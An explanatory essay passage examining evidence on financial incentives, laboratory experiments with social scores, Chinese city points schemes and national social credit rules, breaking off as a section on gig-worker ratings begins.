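Most of the evidence shows that good behaviour fades once the reward stops but does not fall below its original level. *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?* describes a review of 19 studies that paid people to give up smoking. More of the paid smokers quit while the payments continued, but afterwards they did no better or worse than the comparison groups. In the largest study, however, the paid group still had more quitters at 15 months. Nine trials that paid people to lose weight also found no difference at follow-up.

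*Experiences and perceptions of conditional cash incentive provision and cessation* (2025) concerns a trial that gave people with HIV cash for attending their appointments. As in Haifa, behaviour ended up worse. The cash prevented lapses while it lasted, but afterwards these patients engaged with care less than patients who had received standard care. Crowding out is one possible reason. Another is that patients had come to rely on the money for transport to the clinic, in which case they may have wanted to attend as much as ever.

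*Rewarding Altruism?*, by Lacetera, Macis and Slonim, reports a separate field experiment in which donors who received a surprise reward were less likely to give blood later than donors who received nothing. These donors had not been promised a reward when they came, so the result fits the idea that a reward can change how people see their own good deed.

### More good acts or better people

A city that rewards cycling can be satisfied if people cycle, as can a blood bank if it receives safe blood. But someone who has become a better person would also help when no one is rewarding or recording it. Few of these experiments tested for that, and most of those that followed people after the payments ended found that they had gone back to their old habits. Similarly, an employer whose staff stop cheating while they are monitored still has to find out how they behave when they aren't.

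Paying for some good acts can also draw effort away from others. *From motivation to governance* (2026) reports on community health workers in Madagascar who help people with tuberculosis and HIV. They told interviewers that payments had gradually displaced their earlier reasons for doing the work. The payments also changed which tasks they put first and could weaken their commitment to unpaid tasks. This evidence comes from the workers' own accounts, with no unpaid group for comparison. Many of them also wanted permanent contracts and fixed pay, which would recognise their work as a whole without putting a price on each good deed.

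## Laboratory experiments with social scores

The experiments with fines and rewards did not use scores. To study the effect of a visible score, researchers have added one to simple games played for money, where they can measure trust and cooperation in monetary terms. Genevsky (2025), in *Social credit scores reduce interpersonal cooperation and trust*, found that people cooperated and trusted slightly less when they could see each other's scores. But Loefflad and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich found that people trusted each other more under a scoring system they could understand. In both sets of experiments, people with low scores did badly.

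### Two games played for money

In the public goods game, each of four players decides how much of their money to put into a common pot. The experimenter triples the pot and divides it equally among the players, regardless of what each put in. If everyone starts with 50 cents and puts in all of it, each leaves with $1.50, compared with 50 cents if nobody contributes. But a player who contributes nothing while the other three give everything leaves with about $1.63. Each cent a player puts in returns only three-quarters of a cent to that player, so a selfish player gives nothing. Researchers therefore treat the contribution as a measure of cooperation.

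The trust game has two players. A sender decides how much money to pass to a receiver, the experimenter doubles or triples it, and the receiver decides how much to send back. The amount sent measures trust, and the share returned measures trustworthiness. In the Munich version, both players start with 10 credits and the experimenter doubles the transfer. If the sender passes all 10, the receiver holds 30, and returning 15 leaves each player with 15. A receiver who returns half of the doubled transfer gives the sender back what she sent. To leave both players with equal amounts, he must return three-quarters of the doubled transfer, however much she sent.

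### Grades assigned at random

Genevsky's participants answered questions about their education, finances, social status and moral behaviour. He then gave each of them a grade of A, B or C, supposedly based on their answers but actually assigned at random. Any difference in how people treated participants with an A and those with a C therefore came from the grade itself. He registered the plans for all three experiments in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

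In the first experiment, 1,116 online workers played ten rounds of the public goods game, each with new partners, and learned the outcomes only at the end. Some saw everyone's grades from the start. Others played without grades and then played again with them, and their contributions fell by 1.83 when the grades appeared. The paper does not state the unit, but if it is cents, as the 50-cent stake suggests, the fall was less than 4% of what people could give. Genevsky got the same result when he compared only the first version each person played, which he could do without the risk that tiredness in later rounds caused the fall.

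The trust game experiment, with 773 students, gave a weaker result. Students sent 0.17 fewer credits out of ten when they could see grades. Every student played one round without grades and then six with them, so the order of the rounds could explain such a small change.

The partners' grades affected contributions far more than the presence of grades did. Counting an A as 3, a B as 2 and a C as 1, each extra point in the partners' combined grade was associated with a contribution 2.92 higher. If that figure is also in cents, people gave about 17 cents more to a group with three A partners than to one with three C partners, or about a third of the stake. Players with A grades gave the least overall and held back most from low-graded partners. *The rise and fall of cooperation through reputation and group polarization* (Gross and De Dreu, 2019) describes how rules of thumb such as "the enemy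 of a friend is an enemy" can split people into closed groups that cooperate only among themselves. The A players' reluctance to give to low-graded partners looks like a mild form of this.

Senders with low grades also got less money back, even when they had been generous. The students next played as receivers, responding to senders of each grade who had sent high, middling and low amounts. For the same amount sent, they returned about 0.38 credits less for each step down in the sender's grade, so a C sender got back about three-quarters of a credit less than an A sender. The students saw the sender's grade in all of these rounds, so the experiment could not establish whether grades reduced returns overall or only shifted them from C senders to A senders.

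In the third experiment, 557 students rated other players after seeing their grades and how much each had contributed, from $0 to $10, in an earlier round. Players with low grades got worse ratings on all nine traits, including warmth and competence. Generosity also improved their ratings less, except on strategic thinking. Genevsky describes these impressions as resistant to change, which is too strong. His estimates imply that giving $10 raised a C player's trustworthiness rating by roughly three-quarters as much as it raised an A player's. The generous C player was also rated more than a point higher, on a seven-point scale, than an A player who gave nothing.

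The students also had good reason to give the grade some weight, since they believed it summarised a person's record. They were wrong only because the grade was meaningless. The three experiments are therefore good evidence of what happens to someone with the wrong score, but weaker evidence of what happens when scores are accurate.

### Scores based on how people played

The Munich experiment based its scores on what players did. Loefflad and colleagues analysed data from 148 people, mostly students, who played the trust game in groups of four. In each round, a random draw paired the players and decided who would be the sender. Each round had a 95% chance of being followed by another, decided by a die roll, so nobody could plan to cheat in the last one.

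Every player began with 1,000 points and a grade of A. Receivers who returned less than the equal split lost one point for each credit they held back, rising to two points per credit once they returned less than half and four once they returned less than a third. *Factors Influencing Perceived Legitimacy of Social Scoring Systems* (Loefflad, Chen and Grossklags, 2023), a paper on the same 148 people, gives the grade cut-offs: below 985 was a B, below 970 a C, below 955 a D and below 940 an E. A receiver who kept all 20 credits lost 38 points and fell from an A to a C. Players could not regain lost points.

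Senders could look up the receiver's grade before deciding how much to send. In the transparent version, players also saw their own points and the grade cut-offs, while in the opaque version they knew only their grade. Other groups had no scores, but the system still tracked their play in the background and reminded people to be fair when they would have lost a grade.

| | Reminders only | Opaque score | Transparent score |
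|---|---|---|---|
| Average amount sent, out of 10 credits | 6.41 | 6.41 | 7.92 |
| Average share returned | 52% | 59% | 67% |
| Average range of earnings within a group, in credits | 3.97 | 1.84 | 1.26 |

A sender barely gets her money back at a 52% return, but at 67% she makes a profit of about a third on what she sends, so it is not surprising that people sent more. The opaque score made receivers more trustworthy but did not make senders more trusting. One possible reason is that a receiver who held back a few credits usually kept his A in the opaque version and saw no sign of a loss, whereas in the transparent version he saw his points fall.

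The transparent groups also earned more, though the gain was smaller than the paper reports. Each credit sent creates one new credit, so average earnings per round should be 10 plus half the average amount sent. That gives about 13.2 credits for the groups with reminders, close to the reported 13.14, and about 14.0 for the transparent groups. The paper reports 14.95 for the transparent groups, but they would have had to send nearly everything they had to earn that much. The figure is probably a misprint for 13.95, which would make the gain about 6%.

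Senders punished low grades more harshly when the scoring was transparent. They sent about 2.8 fewer credits to players with a B, and 6.7 fewer to players with a C, than to players with an A. In the opaque version, the reductions were 2.0 and 3.5. Senders in the transparent version also agreed more closely on how to treat each grade, perhaps because they understood what a player had to do to lose an A. A player who dropped to a C after one selfish round had no way to earn the trust back.

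Players nevertheless rated the transparent system's procedures as fairer, at 4.14 out of 5 compared with 3.77 for the opaque system. In the opaque version, players who had lost more trust after a downgrade had a lower opinion of the system, but the transparent version showed no such link. On privacy, however, Loefflad, Chen and Grossklags found that players who felt controlled by the transparent system intended to behave less fairly in future. They found no such link for the opaque system. These links are correlations among about 50 people in each version, so they are only suggestive.

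### Why the results differ

Players in Genevsky's experiments could not change their grades, so the grades gave them no reason to be generous. The experiments therefore test how people interpret a score, but not how the incentive to earn a good one affects them. The review *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* cites several experiments in which people cooperated more, even with members of other groups, when their own reputations were at stake.

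The Munich game shows how the incentive works. A receiver who keeps all 20 credits instead of returning 15 gains 15 at once but drops to a C. Each time a sender checks his grade after that, he is trusted with 6.7 fewer credits. If he now plays fairly, he earns half of what he is trusted with, so he loses about 3.4 credits per check, and five checks wipe out the gain. He can expect to be the receiver nine or ten more times, and senders in the transparent version checked grades about 60% of the time, so cheating once early in the game is likely to lose him money. In Genevsky's games, people met each partner only once and didn't learn what had happened until the end.

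However, an accurate record of past behavior does not guarantee cooperation, even when people play repeatedly. In *Reputation Effects in Social Networks Do Not Promote Cooperation* (Corten, Rosenkranz and colleagues, 2016), 156 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, in which each player does better by cheating but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Players cooperated no more when they saw the outcomes of all the games in their group of six than when they saw only their own.

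The scores also measured different things. A Munich grade recorded how a player had treated people in the same game, which is what a sender most wants to know. Genevsky's grade was presented as a summary of schooling, money and morals, and even a genuine grade of that kind might be a poor predictor of how someone plays a public goods game. In the 1920s tests of children's honesty, a child's conduct in one kind of test was similarly a poor guide to conduct in another. This explanation also fits an experiment with real ratings, reported in *Do Reputation Systems Undermine Trust?* (Kuwabara, 2015), in which people who recalled their own eBay feedback scores became more trusting and trustworthy.

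Part of the disagreement may come from how many people had good grades. Genevsky showed his players as many C partners as A partners. In the transparent Munich groups, most players kept their A to the end, so senders mostly met people they had reason to trust. If A, B and C grades had been equally common there, senders would have sent about 3.2 credits less on average than they sent to an A, based on the estimates above. Nobody could send more than 10, so the average would have been at most about 6.8, not far above the 6.4 in the groups with reminders. The same system could therefore raise total trust or barely change it, depending on how many people get low grades.

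An operator can't solve this by giving everyone an A, because people would then learn nothing from the grade. *Scarce and directly beneficial reputations support cooperation* describes a game in which players scored one another from 0 to 100. The scores supported cooperation when players had a limited number of points to give and a good score was worth money.

The two programmes also used different baselines. Genevsky compared grades with no information, while Loefflad and colleagues compared scores with fairness reminders, which may have improved behaviour by themselves. If so, the Munich scores would have looked even better compared with no information. Players in every version also knew an institution was monitoring them, so the experiment cannot show how they would have behaved unwatched.

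### When people can choose their partners

The Munich scores reduced inequality, but that may depend on the random pairing, which gave everyone regular turns as a receiver and so chances to earn. In a real market, buyers pick their sellers, and a seller without a record may never get a first customer.

*Arbitrary Inequality in Reputation Systems* (Frey and van de Rijt, 2016) describes an experiment with 336 people. In each round, one of four buyers chose whether to trust one of four sellers. If the buyer trusted nobody, both sides got 30 points. If the chosen seller was honest, each got 50, and if the seller cheated, the seller got 80 or 100 and the buyer got nothing. Some buyers saw only their own past dealings, and others saw everyone's.

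Sharing the records led to more honest deals, but also to more inequality between sellers. After an honest deal, the next buyer who could see it chose the same seller 59% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. After five honest deals in a row, buyers always chose that seller. This pattern disappeared when cheating was not profitable, so buyers were avoiding risk, not just copying each other.

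In one version the four buyers formed two pairs, and each pair could see only its own records. A seller who was popular with one pair often got no business from the other. If the popular sellers had just been more honest, both pairs should have favored them. A newcomer can therefore suffer even under a perfectly accurate score, because he has had no chance to build a record. Frey and van de Rijt suggest that young people and migrants could lose out in this way.

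### Scores carried into unrelated decisions

In real systems, a score from one setting can affect someone's treatment in another, a practice that European law restricts. Loefflad and Grossklags (2024), in *How the Types of Consequences in Social Scoring Systems Shape People's Perceptions*, studied how people react to this. They had 375 people play 18 rounds of the trust game with private scores that senders could not see. Then they asked the players to imagine that their city used the scores either to help decide university admissions or to hand out cultural benefits. Players with more than 985 points got the benefit, and 92 of the 375 did not.

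People with good scores rated the system as more legitimate than people with bad scores did (3.34 out of 5, compared with 2.90) and more effective (3.53, compared with 2.83). Surprisingly, perceived legitimacy did not depend on whether the score affected university admission or only cultural perks, though this may be because the consequences were imaginary.

People with bad scores also said they would behave better next time. They intended to return a share of the money that was 21 percentage points higher than what they had returned on their first turn as receiver, while people with good scores hardly changed. Some of that rise would probably have happened without any score, because the bad group had returned unusually little, and unusual results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. These people also had no money at stake when they answered.

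Loefflad and Grossklags suggest that players with bad scores may have felt coerced, because their willingness to behave fairly was unrelated to whether they thought the system was legitimate, while the two were related among players with good scores. This is plausible, but the group with good scores was three times as large, so a weak link would have been easier to detect there. The groups also differed from the start, because players earned their scores. People who care less about sharing equally may dislike a system that promotes equal sharing, whatever score they get.

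### From the laboratory to real systems

No independent team appears to have repeated Genevsky's experiments or the Munich comparison of transparent and opaque scores. Most of the players were students, and the online workers were not a representative sample either. Stakes were also low. Genevsky's online players had a 50-cent bonus to divide, his trust game used credits for avoiding a dull task, and the Munich players earned about 12 to 17 euros per session on average. People may follow a grade readily when little depends on it and when the experimenter's only apparent reason for showing it is for them to use it.

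Genevsky had enough people and rounds to detect very small changes, so the falls in trust and cooperation he found could be too small to matter despite their low p-values. The differences in how people treated A and C partners are larger and more certain. The Munich study had only 39 groups across its three versions, and players in the same group affected one another's behaviour. One unusually friendly or hostile group could therefore shift an average, and the opaque groups in particular differed widely from one another in final wealth.

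The Munich experiment is close to a best case for scoring. A computer recorded every act without error, everyone received the same starting money, and the score measured exactly the conduct it was meant to encourage. Players could not game the score because they could keep it high only by returning money. A city that awards points for a long list of unrelated good deeds has none of these advantages. The results are more relevant to a platform that scores sellers on whether they deliver what they sold, although people can fake reviews there too.

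Genevsky's random grades are closer to the worst case, in which a score looks official but contains no information. Real scores lie in between, and someone whose record contains a mistake is in much the same position as his C players. The Rotterdam School of Management, where he works, concludes that systems should give people a real way to recover from a low score. This advice is sensible, but neither programme tested it, because Genevsky's grades never changed and the Munich scores could only fall.

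## Points systems for residents of Chinese cities

Several dozen Chinese cities add points to residents' scores for good acts and subtract points for bad ones. China has no national score that decides whether a citizen may board a train, although accounts from outside the country often merge the city schemes into such a score. *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, by the Berlin think tank MERICS, explains that the government never planned one. MERICS describes the social credit system as a loose set of files, lists and ratings that officials use mainly to enforce existing laws, and mainly against companies. The city scores are a small part of the system, but they come closest to moral scoring.

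### Blacklists, credit records and commercial scores

"Social credit" can refer to blacklists of serious lawbreakers, the government's financial credit records, commercial scores from technology firms, or the points systems of some cities, according to *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*, a Stanford SCCEI research brief on a 2024 study by Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas.

The travel bans come from the blacklists, the best known of which names people who have not complied with a court judgment, often an order to pay a debt. People on this list can be barred from flying, taking high-speed trains, staying in luxury hotels or sending their children to expensive private schools. The South China Morning Post's early 2019 report *The complex reality of China's social credit system* gives official figures of 17 million plane tickets and 5.4 million high-speed rail tickets blocked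 by the end of 2018. The number of people affected was probably much smaller, because one person can account for many blocked tickets.

Getting off a blacklist can be hard. Mistreanu (2018), in *Life Inside China's Social Credit Laboratory*, describes how Liu Hu, an investigative journalist, lost a defamation case and paid the fine into the wrong account. He learned he was blacklisted when he could not buy a plane ticket on a travel app. He paid again, sent the judge a picture of the transfer and eventually pleaded with the judge in person, but his name stayed on the list. Blacklists can also hurt people who have broken no rule. MERICS reports that some public schools turned away children whose parents were on the debtors' list, a practice that went beyond the list's official purpose.

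The central bank's financial records cover borrowing and repayment, as credit reports do elsewhere. Commercial scores are optional. The best known is Sesame Credit, or Zhima Credit, which is part of the payment app Alipay. In 2015 its technology director said that buying nappies would count as responsible behaviour and that playing video games for hours could count against a user. Its general manager later told Mistreanu that the score does not try to measure character, honesty or moral value. Both statements can be true if the score only forecasts repayment.

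Chinese citizens mix these systems up too. *“信用中国”包治所有信用问题？* (2026), a commentary on the business news site Caixin, criticises a video in which a well-known economist treated court blacklists, bank records and platform ratings as one problem with one solution. Someone who does not know which record is causing the trouble may go to the wrong office or pay an agent who promises to clean up the record.

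Researchers also disagree about how many cities score their residents. Stanford SCCEI reports 19 out of about 330 cities. Chen and Grossklags (2025), in *Algorithmic regulation at the city level in China*, found 56 personal scoring systems in data from early 2024, one of them covering the whole province of Hainan. Part of the gap is probably because their count includes schemes that had barely begun, such as Hohhot's, which had no clear scoring method. China has almost 700 cities at the prefecture and county levels, so even by the higher count, the great majority do not score their residents.

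### Meritown's 389 rules

Liu and Rona-Tas studied the scheme in "Meritown", their pseudonym for a national model city of about a million people in the northeast. They analysed its 2019 scoring regulation and 45 other policy documents, and drew on more than 100 interviews with residents and officials.

Every adult in Meritown starts with 1,000 points, which is an A grade. Of the 389 rules, 124 add points and 265 take them away. Each resident's points total determines their grade, and there are eight grades from AAA to D. Banks and the traffic police supply some of the records. Staff of village and neighbourhood committees report everyday behaviour, such as how people dispose of their rubbish. Residents with an AAA get perks such as cheaper heating, while the police monitor those with a D. Residents can appeal online against their scores.

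| Recorded act in Meritown | Points |
|---|---|
| Taking part in disease control during the pandemic | +100 |
| 300 hours of volunteering | +50 |
| 10 hours of volunteering | +2 |
| Not wearing a mask during the pandemic | −10 |
| Working as a private tutor while teaching at a public school | −20 |
| Heading a company that goes bankrupt | −50 |
| Abusing a family member | −50 |

A resident who abuses a relative can cancel the 50-point penalty with 300 hours of volunteering, or nearly six hours a week for a year. (The ordinary rate would give 60 points for those hours, so the 50 points may be a separate award.) The resident then returns to 1,000 points, the same score as a neighbour with nothing on record. A family looking for someone to care for an elderly parent would want to tell the two apart, but couldn't do so from their scores.

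Any system that adds unlike acts together has this problem, but the point values here make it worse. The head of a bankrupt company loses as many points as someone who abuses a relative, even if the business failed through bad luck. The rule makes the same deduction regardless of intent and circumstances, which a court would consider before punishing anyone.

To prevent such trade-offs, Meritown's officials immediately lower a resident's grade for any of 71 severe offences. A drunk-driving conviction, for example, takes someone from AAA to B. Political acts are the largest group, at 25% of these offences, while moral and ethical ones make up 10%.

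The law already punished about two-thirds of the acts that cost points in Meritown, and 83% of the severe ones. For those acts, the score adds a second penalty. The other third, roughly 90 rules, let officials penalise conduct that the law does not punish. Officials can also change the rules much faster than a legislature can change the law. They quickly added points for masks and disease control during the pandemic, and created more rewards for volunteering when the city was promoting civic engagement.

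### Penalties for petitioning

Petitioning means asking higher officials to step in when local ones have failed to deal with a complaint. It is legal in China, but local governments often try to discourage it. In Meritown, 67% of the political offences on the points list involve petitioning.

Rongcheng, a city in Shandong province, introduced its own petitioning rules in July 2018. Petitioners lose 50 points for pleading their case near the site of a major government meeting, and those who petition in "sensitive areas" of Beijing drop straight to a D grade. Another rule deducts ten points each time someone uses the online system to complain repeatedly "in spite". The South China Morning Post reports that a man named Gao sent more than 1,000 online letters about his mother's two-decade medical dispute. The city applied the ten-point rule to him 95 times in three weeks. He lost 950 points and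 fell to a D, which bars people from government jobs and subsidies and restricts their access to loans.

If officials are concerned that 1,000 letters about one case waste time that other petitioners need, they could limit repeat submissions without affecting Gao's chances of a job or a loan. The rule also lets the authorities decide whether a complaint is spiteful, even though petitions are often about their own failings. Few penalties damage contestability more, because residents who press a grievance against the government risk a worse grade.

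### Unequal chances to earn points

Meritown's rules favor urban residents over rural residents. Rural residents face 28% of the penalties and get 6% of the opportunities for rewards, compared with 12% and 48% for urban residents. These are percentages of rules, so they do not measure how many points each group won or lost.

Government employees have more ways to reach an AAA rating than ordinary residents, who depend mostly on small rewards such as the two points for ten hours of volunteering. Employees are also monitored more closely and can lose points for playing cards at work or being rude to the public. Since 2020, they have had to earn bonus points by volunteering every year to stay eligible for promotion. Their volunteer hours are therefore poor evidence of generosity, as Bénabou and Tirole's model of rewarded good deeds would predict.

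*Moral Digital Governance on the Ground*, presented at a conference in August 2026, examines another northern city, which it calls Longshan, using 135 interviews and 2.36 million participation records from 2019 to 2023. The most active and highest-scoring residents were the *dama*, roughly "aunties", who had plenty of free time and knew the people running the scheme. Party members with jobs came second in activity because they had less time. Some sanitation and maintenance workers had scores near zero despite taking part many times, mainly because they lacked connections to the organisers.

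Longshan's rules use volunteer hours to separate low-scoring community activities from high-scoring city ones, but staff applied the rules flexibly, so two people could receive very different scores for similar work. Nobody could find this unfairness by reading the rules alone. The pattern comes from a single city, and the explanation for it comes from interviews.

Residents can also gain points by spending money. In Jiakuang Majia, a village in Rongcheng with its own points scheme, a man received two points for eight hours' work installing a basketball hoop, while another villager received 30 for donating a television worth 3,000 yuan (about $445). At his rate, the first man would have to work 120 hours to earn as many. A couple also received ten points each because their son was serving in the army in Tibet, so those points reflected his conduct rather than theirs.

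### What residents of Rongcheng said

Rongcheng starts every adult with 1,000 points, and had about 740,000 adult residents when Mistreanu visited. Residents lose five points for a traffic ticket and gain 30 for a city-level award, given for heroism or for helping one's family through hardship. The deputy director of the scheme's office told her that every change to a score had to be based on official documents. About 90% of residents had an A. Since everyone starts with 1,000 points, many of them may have had an A only because nobody had recorded anything significant about them.

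The scheme uses much less technology than its reputation suggests. In Jiakuang Majia, Yang Qiuyun was one of ten "information gatherers" who wrote down villagers' donations and unpaid work with pen and paper. She added up the points every month on an old calculator and said the job left her no time to farm. High scorers received extra rice, cooking oil and cash. According to Yang, nobody in her part of the village lost a point in the scheme's first year, though the rules allowed deductions for littering or neglecting elderly parents.

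Residents gave the two reporters different impressions. Mistreanu met people who spoke of the top scorers with pride, and a woman in the First Morning Light neighbourhood who saw no downside to the scheme. That neighbourhood had added its own penalties, including one for illegally spreading religion. The South China Morning Post's reporter later met a young shopkeeper in the same neighbourhood who worked opposite a notice board about the scheme and thought it was for retirees with little to do. A taxi driver dismissed the score as propaganda. Both reporters found that many residents did not know the scheme existed, and some learned of it only when they needed a printout of their score for a home loan.

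Public employees took more notice of the score. Permanent posts at public institutions required at least an A. Wang Shuhong, a senior staff member at the city hospital, said she drove more carefully because she would now lose points as well as money for a traffic offence. She thought that much of the public might not know about the score, but that it bound people like her.

### Low awareness in Xiamen and Fuzhou

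In 2018 the cities of Xiamen and Fuzhou launched milder, voluntary schemes. A team writing for Digital Asia Hub studied them in the spring of 2019. The cities calculated scores of up to 1,000 from government records, without using machine learning or data on shopping or social media posts. Fuzhou residents could lose between 5 and 150 points for breaking the law, but a low score brought no penalty beyond the loss of perks. Officials said they had no plans to add penalties because they lacked the legal backing.

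| | Fuzhou | Xiamen |
|---|---|---|
| Registered users | 1.7 million | 210,059 |
| Users who had claimed a benefit at least once | 64% | 53% |
| Average weekly searches for the score on Baidu, early 2019 | about 120 | about 50 |
| Posts naming the score on the social network Weibo, up to May 2019 | 53 | 26 |

Fuzhou's system had 1.7 million users, more than a fifth of the city's population, but several of those the team interviewed had a score only because they used the city's app to ride the subway. They knew little about the score, even though 686 or more cut their fares by 20%. In Xiamen, the team met nobody outside the library who had heard of the score. Reporters for The Nation likewise found nobody in Hangzhou who knew of that city's early municipal score. Chen and Grossklags put the Hangzhou score's registered users at over five million by 2024, but the Fuzhou interviews suggest that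 registration may not indicate interest.

A score cannot encourage people to behave well if they have never heard of it, and those who have may still not know what it rewards. Chen and Grossklags examined four personal scoring systems and found that none disclosed how much weight each factor carried. Fuzhou's model included a factor called "employment strength", which was meant to measure how hard-working and conscientious a person was.

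### Evidence on behaviour

The most striking report of better behaviour comes from Rongcheng, where Mistreanu saw cars stop for people at pedestrian crossings, which she had never seen in another Chinese city. Chen, a 32-year-old entrepreneur, told her that drivers had at first worried about losing points but had since got used to stopping. If he is right, the penalty led drivers to form a good habit, the opposite of what happened with the Haifa day-care fines. But Chen could still lose points for not stopping, so nobody knows whether the habit would survive without the penalty. Drivers also faced ordinary traffic fines, and Mistreanu had no figures from before the scheme or from a similar city without one.

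Xiamen's library offers a clearer case of a perk changing behaviour. Library figures showed that the number of borrowers had grown by 370% since members could use their score to borrow without a deposit. Waiving the deposit for everyone might have had the same effect, and the increase does not mean that people in Xiamen became more trustworthy.

Some official counts of good deeds are false, so the counts aren't conclusive evidence. *Metricocracy* (Liu, 2025), a talk based on fieldwork inside the social credit bureaucracy, describes selective data collection and widespread fabrication. Local officials and citizens acted as if the system worked but admitted in private that it was futile. Liu argues that it survives because it helps officials' careers. *Governing Everything*, a dissertation on Meritown, compares the resulting data to a zoo because officials recorded only certain groups for certain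 purposes, creating a controlled display of good conduct.

Chen and Grossklags argue instead that the rigid and fairly transparent technology makes the system harder to game. But they worked from public documents, while Liu observed the bureaucracy firsthand, so his account deserves more weight on this point. Their own research also suggests a motive for local officials to fabricate impressive records, since the central authorities score cities on how well they carry out social credit policy. Goodhart's law then applies to the people running the scheme as well as to the residents.

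Most of the statistical studies of pilot cities concern companies, so they cannot supply the missing evidence on individuals. Digital Asia Hub called for researchers to compare law-abiding behaviour in Fuzhou and Xiamen with that in cities without scores. Differences in wealth could distort this comparison, because the personal scoring systems are concentrated in the richer east of the country. If Fuzhou had fewer traffic deaths than a poorer inland city, better roads might be the reason. A stronger design would follow both cities for years before and after scoring began in Fuzhou, using outcomes that the scoring office does not control, such as hospital records.

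*State-Firm Co-production of China's Social Credit System*, a dissertation from the University of California, Berkeley, concludes that the system failed to strengthen social trust and was mostly a show of good government. Its evidence is qualitative and concerns technology companies' dealings with the state, so it does not measure how residents behaved. The city scores probably affected public employees, whose jobs and promotions were at stake, but had little effect on most other people. This judgement is based on interviews and low public awareness of the scores, and a good study of individual conduct could overturn it.

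### What public approval can show

Some residents like these schemes, which is understandable because fraud, counterfeit goods and food safety scandals have made many people in China wary of strangers and businesses. But surveys record people's opinions of the system as they know it, and much of what they know comes from the state. There were few Weibo posts about the Xiamen and Fuzhou scores, and most came from local government accounts and media outlets. *Protecting society from itself* (Steinhardt and Göbel, 2026), a study of how people justify the system on Chinese social media, found that the state had some success in presenting it as protection against a society without norms.

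Opinion was much harsher in 2010, when a newspaper printed the details of a scheme in Suining, a county in Jiangsu province. Knight (2025) recounts in *Trust is good, control is better* that the county consulted residents, collected 5,000 questionnaires and revised its plan 19 times. The final scheme gave everyone 1,000 points and listed 29 acts that changed the total. People lost 35 points for breaking the one-child policy, enough to lose an A, which required more than 970. They lost 100 for spreading misinformation. In March 2010 the county published people's names, addresses, recorded acts and scores on the front page of a local paper.

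County officials were proud of the scheme and invited reporters from *Southern Metropolis Daily*, which then published a scathing article. Other critics compared the grades to the "good citizen certificates" that Japanese forces issued during their occupation of China. Mistreanu writes that the county cancelled the scheme, but Knight found that it removed only some of the deductions and kept the changes secret from the press. The criticism came from journalists and academics, so it does not show what most residents thought. Few residents had heard of the scheme, despite the consultation.

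People may also keep their doubts to themselves. Mistreanu noticed that nobody around Rongcheng wanted to discuss difficult times with a foreign journalist, and residents who know they can lose points for complaining have a reason to be careful with pollsters. High approval in a survey could therefore reflect a combination of real support, official messaging and caution. Researchers could isolate the effect of official messaging by telling a random half of their respondents about the penalties for petitioning and comparing the two groups' answers.

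### National rules since 2025

The central government has been trying to standardise the system. MERICS reported in 2022 that pilot schemes that used points to push people beyond their legal duties had either closed or become voluntary. Some local scoring has continued, since the Longshan researchers were observing a scheme there until 2025. In March 2025, the State Council and the Communist Party leadership published a 23-measure guideline calling for unified rules across the country. The state planning agency said the system must guard against collecting too much information.

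A national list now sets out which kinds of misconduct can lead to social credit penalties. The 2025 edition ties each penalty to an existing legal source, according to a guide for companies by CMS, an international law firm. This makes it harder to justify punishing someone just for a low points total. However, the accepted sources include administrative documents and guiding opinions as well as laws, which makes the limit less strict.

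New rules on credit repair took effect on 1 April 2026. They give offenders a way back, which the laboratory scores of Genevsky and the Munich team did not. CMS sets out how long a company's record stays public:

| Seriousness | Earliest removal on application | Automatic removal |
|---|---|---|
| Most serious | 1 year | usually 3 years |
| Medium | 3 months | 1 year |
| Least serious, usually not published | once the company has met its obligations | 3 months |

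To have a record removed early, a company must show that it has corrected the misconduct and sign a written commitment. It can also object to a record it thinks is wrong. The national website, Credit China, checks only for problems such as errors, omissions and expired entries, so a company that disputes the decision itself must go to the authority that made it. Liu Hu had already gone to his local court and pleaded with the judge, so a formal right to object may not help much unless someone has to respond to the objection.

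经济日报's *信用修复没有方便之门* (2026), a commentary in the state newspaper Economic Daily, explains that credit repair changes a record's status from unrepaired to repaired but leaves the facts on file. The central bank went further with its separate financial records. Caixin Global's *The Economic Logic Behind China's Credit Amnesty* (2025) describes a one-time removal of records of overdue debts of up to 10,000 yuan (about $1,380) from 2020 to 2025, provided that the borrower repaid them in full by 31 March 2026. Neither measure would obviously help someone like Gao, who had points deducted by a city for petitioning.

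China has no national social credit law. The government published a draft in November 2022, and NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law* listed it as not yet enacted in January 2026. CMS, whose guide covers only companies, had seen no further news of it by April. Under the draft, records of official decisions about companies would generally be kept for five years, and officials who break its rules could be fined. Companies may get a unified rating before the law passes, because the State Council released a plan for one on 2 April 2026. The plan does not extend the rating to individuals.

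### Lin Jianxing on adding AI

In October 2026 Lin Jianxing, a doctoral candidate in law at Sichuan University, published a study of how AI would affect Chinese social rating systems. IANS's *AI could turn China's social rating system into surveillance tool, scholar warns* (2026) summarises it from a report in the South China Morning Post. Lin argues that AI could help agencies assess risks and direct public resources to the people who need them. But he warns that it could make ratings opaque and discriminatory, and that detailed profiles built from people's digital traces could turn the rating systems from a tool for managing risk into one for watching behaviour. Ratings can affect people's healthcare, loans and access to government programmes even when they don't change anyone's formal rights. Lin calls for transparent procedures, reliable algorithms and clear limits on official power.

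Lin's main example of a benefit is a platform in Anhui province that combines government data to find people on low incomes who may need welfare. This is a sensible use of the technology, but the platform is used to find need, not to judge conduct, so its success would not show that AI can score morality fairly. Lin's study is a legal analysis and did not test any system on residents.

For the city schemes, the danger Lin describes is still mostly in the future. MERICS found that social credit was the least digitised of China's technology-driven monitoring programmes, and that far more invasive surveillance was going on elsewhere in the security services. Lawmakers have also shown some caution. In 2021 they revised the law on administrative penalties to try to ensure that people review digitally collected evidence. Yang could follow only one corner of one village, but a model processing messages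 and camera footage would not be limited in that way.

However, AI would not remove the fabrication or the favouritism. If a city trained a model on its past scores, the model would learn from records that officials had selected or made up. In a place like Longshan, it could learn to give high scores to people with free time and friends among the organisers, and low scores to street cleaners.

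## Customer ratings of gig workers

Gig workers use apps to find short jobs, such as driving passengers or delivering groceries, and most of these apps ask the customer to rate the worker afterwards. Workers watch their ratings closely because their income depends on them, whereas few residents of Xiamen or Fuzhou knew about their city's score. Ratings probably improve the parts of a service that customers can see, but they also reflect customers' prejudices and mistakes, and some workers put up with mistreatment to protect their average.

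### How a star becomes income

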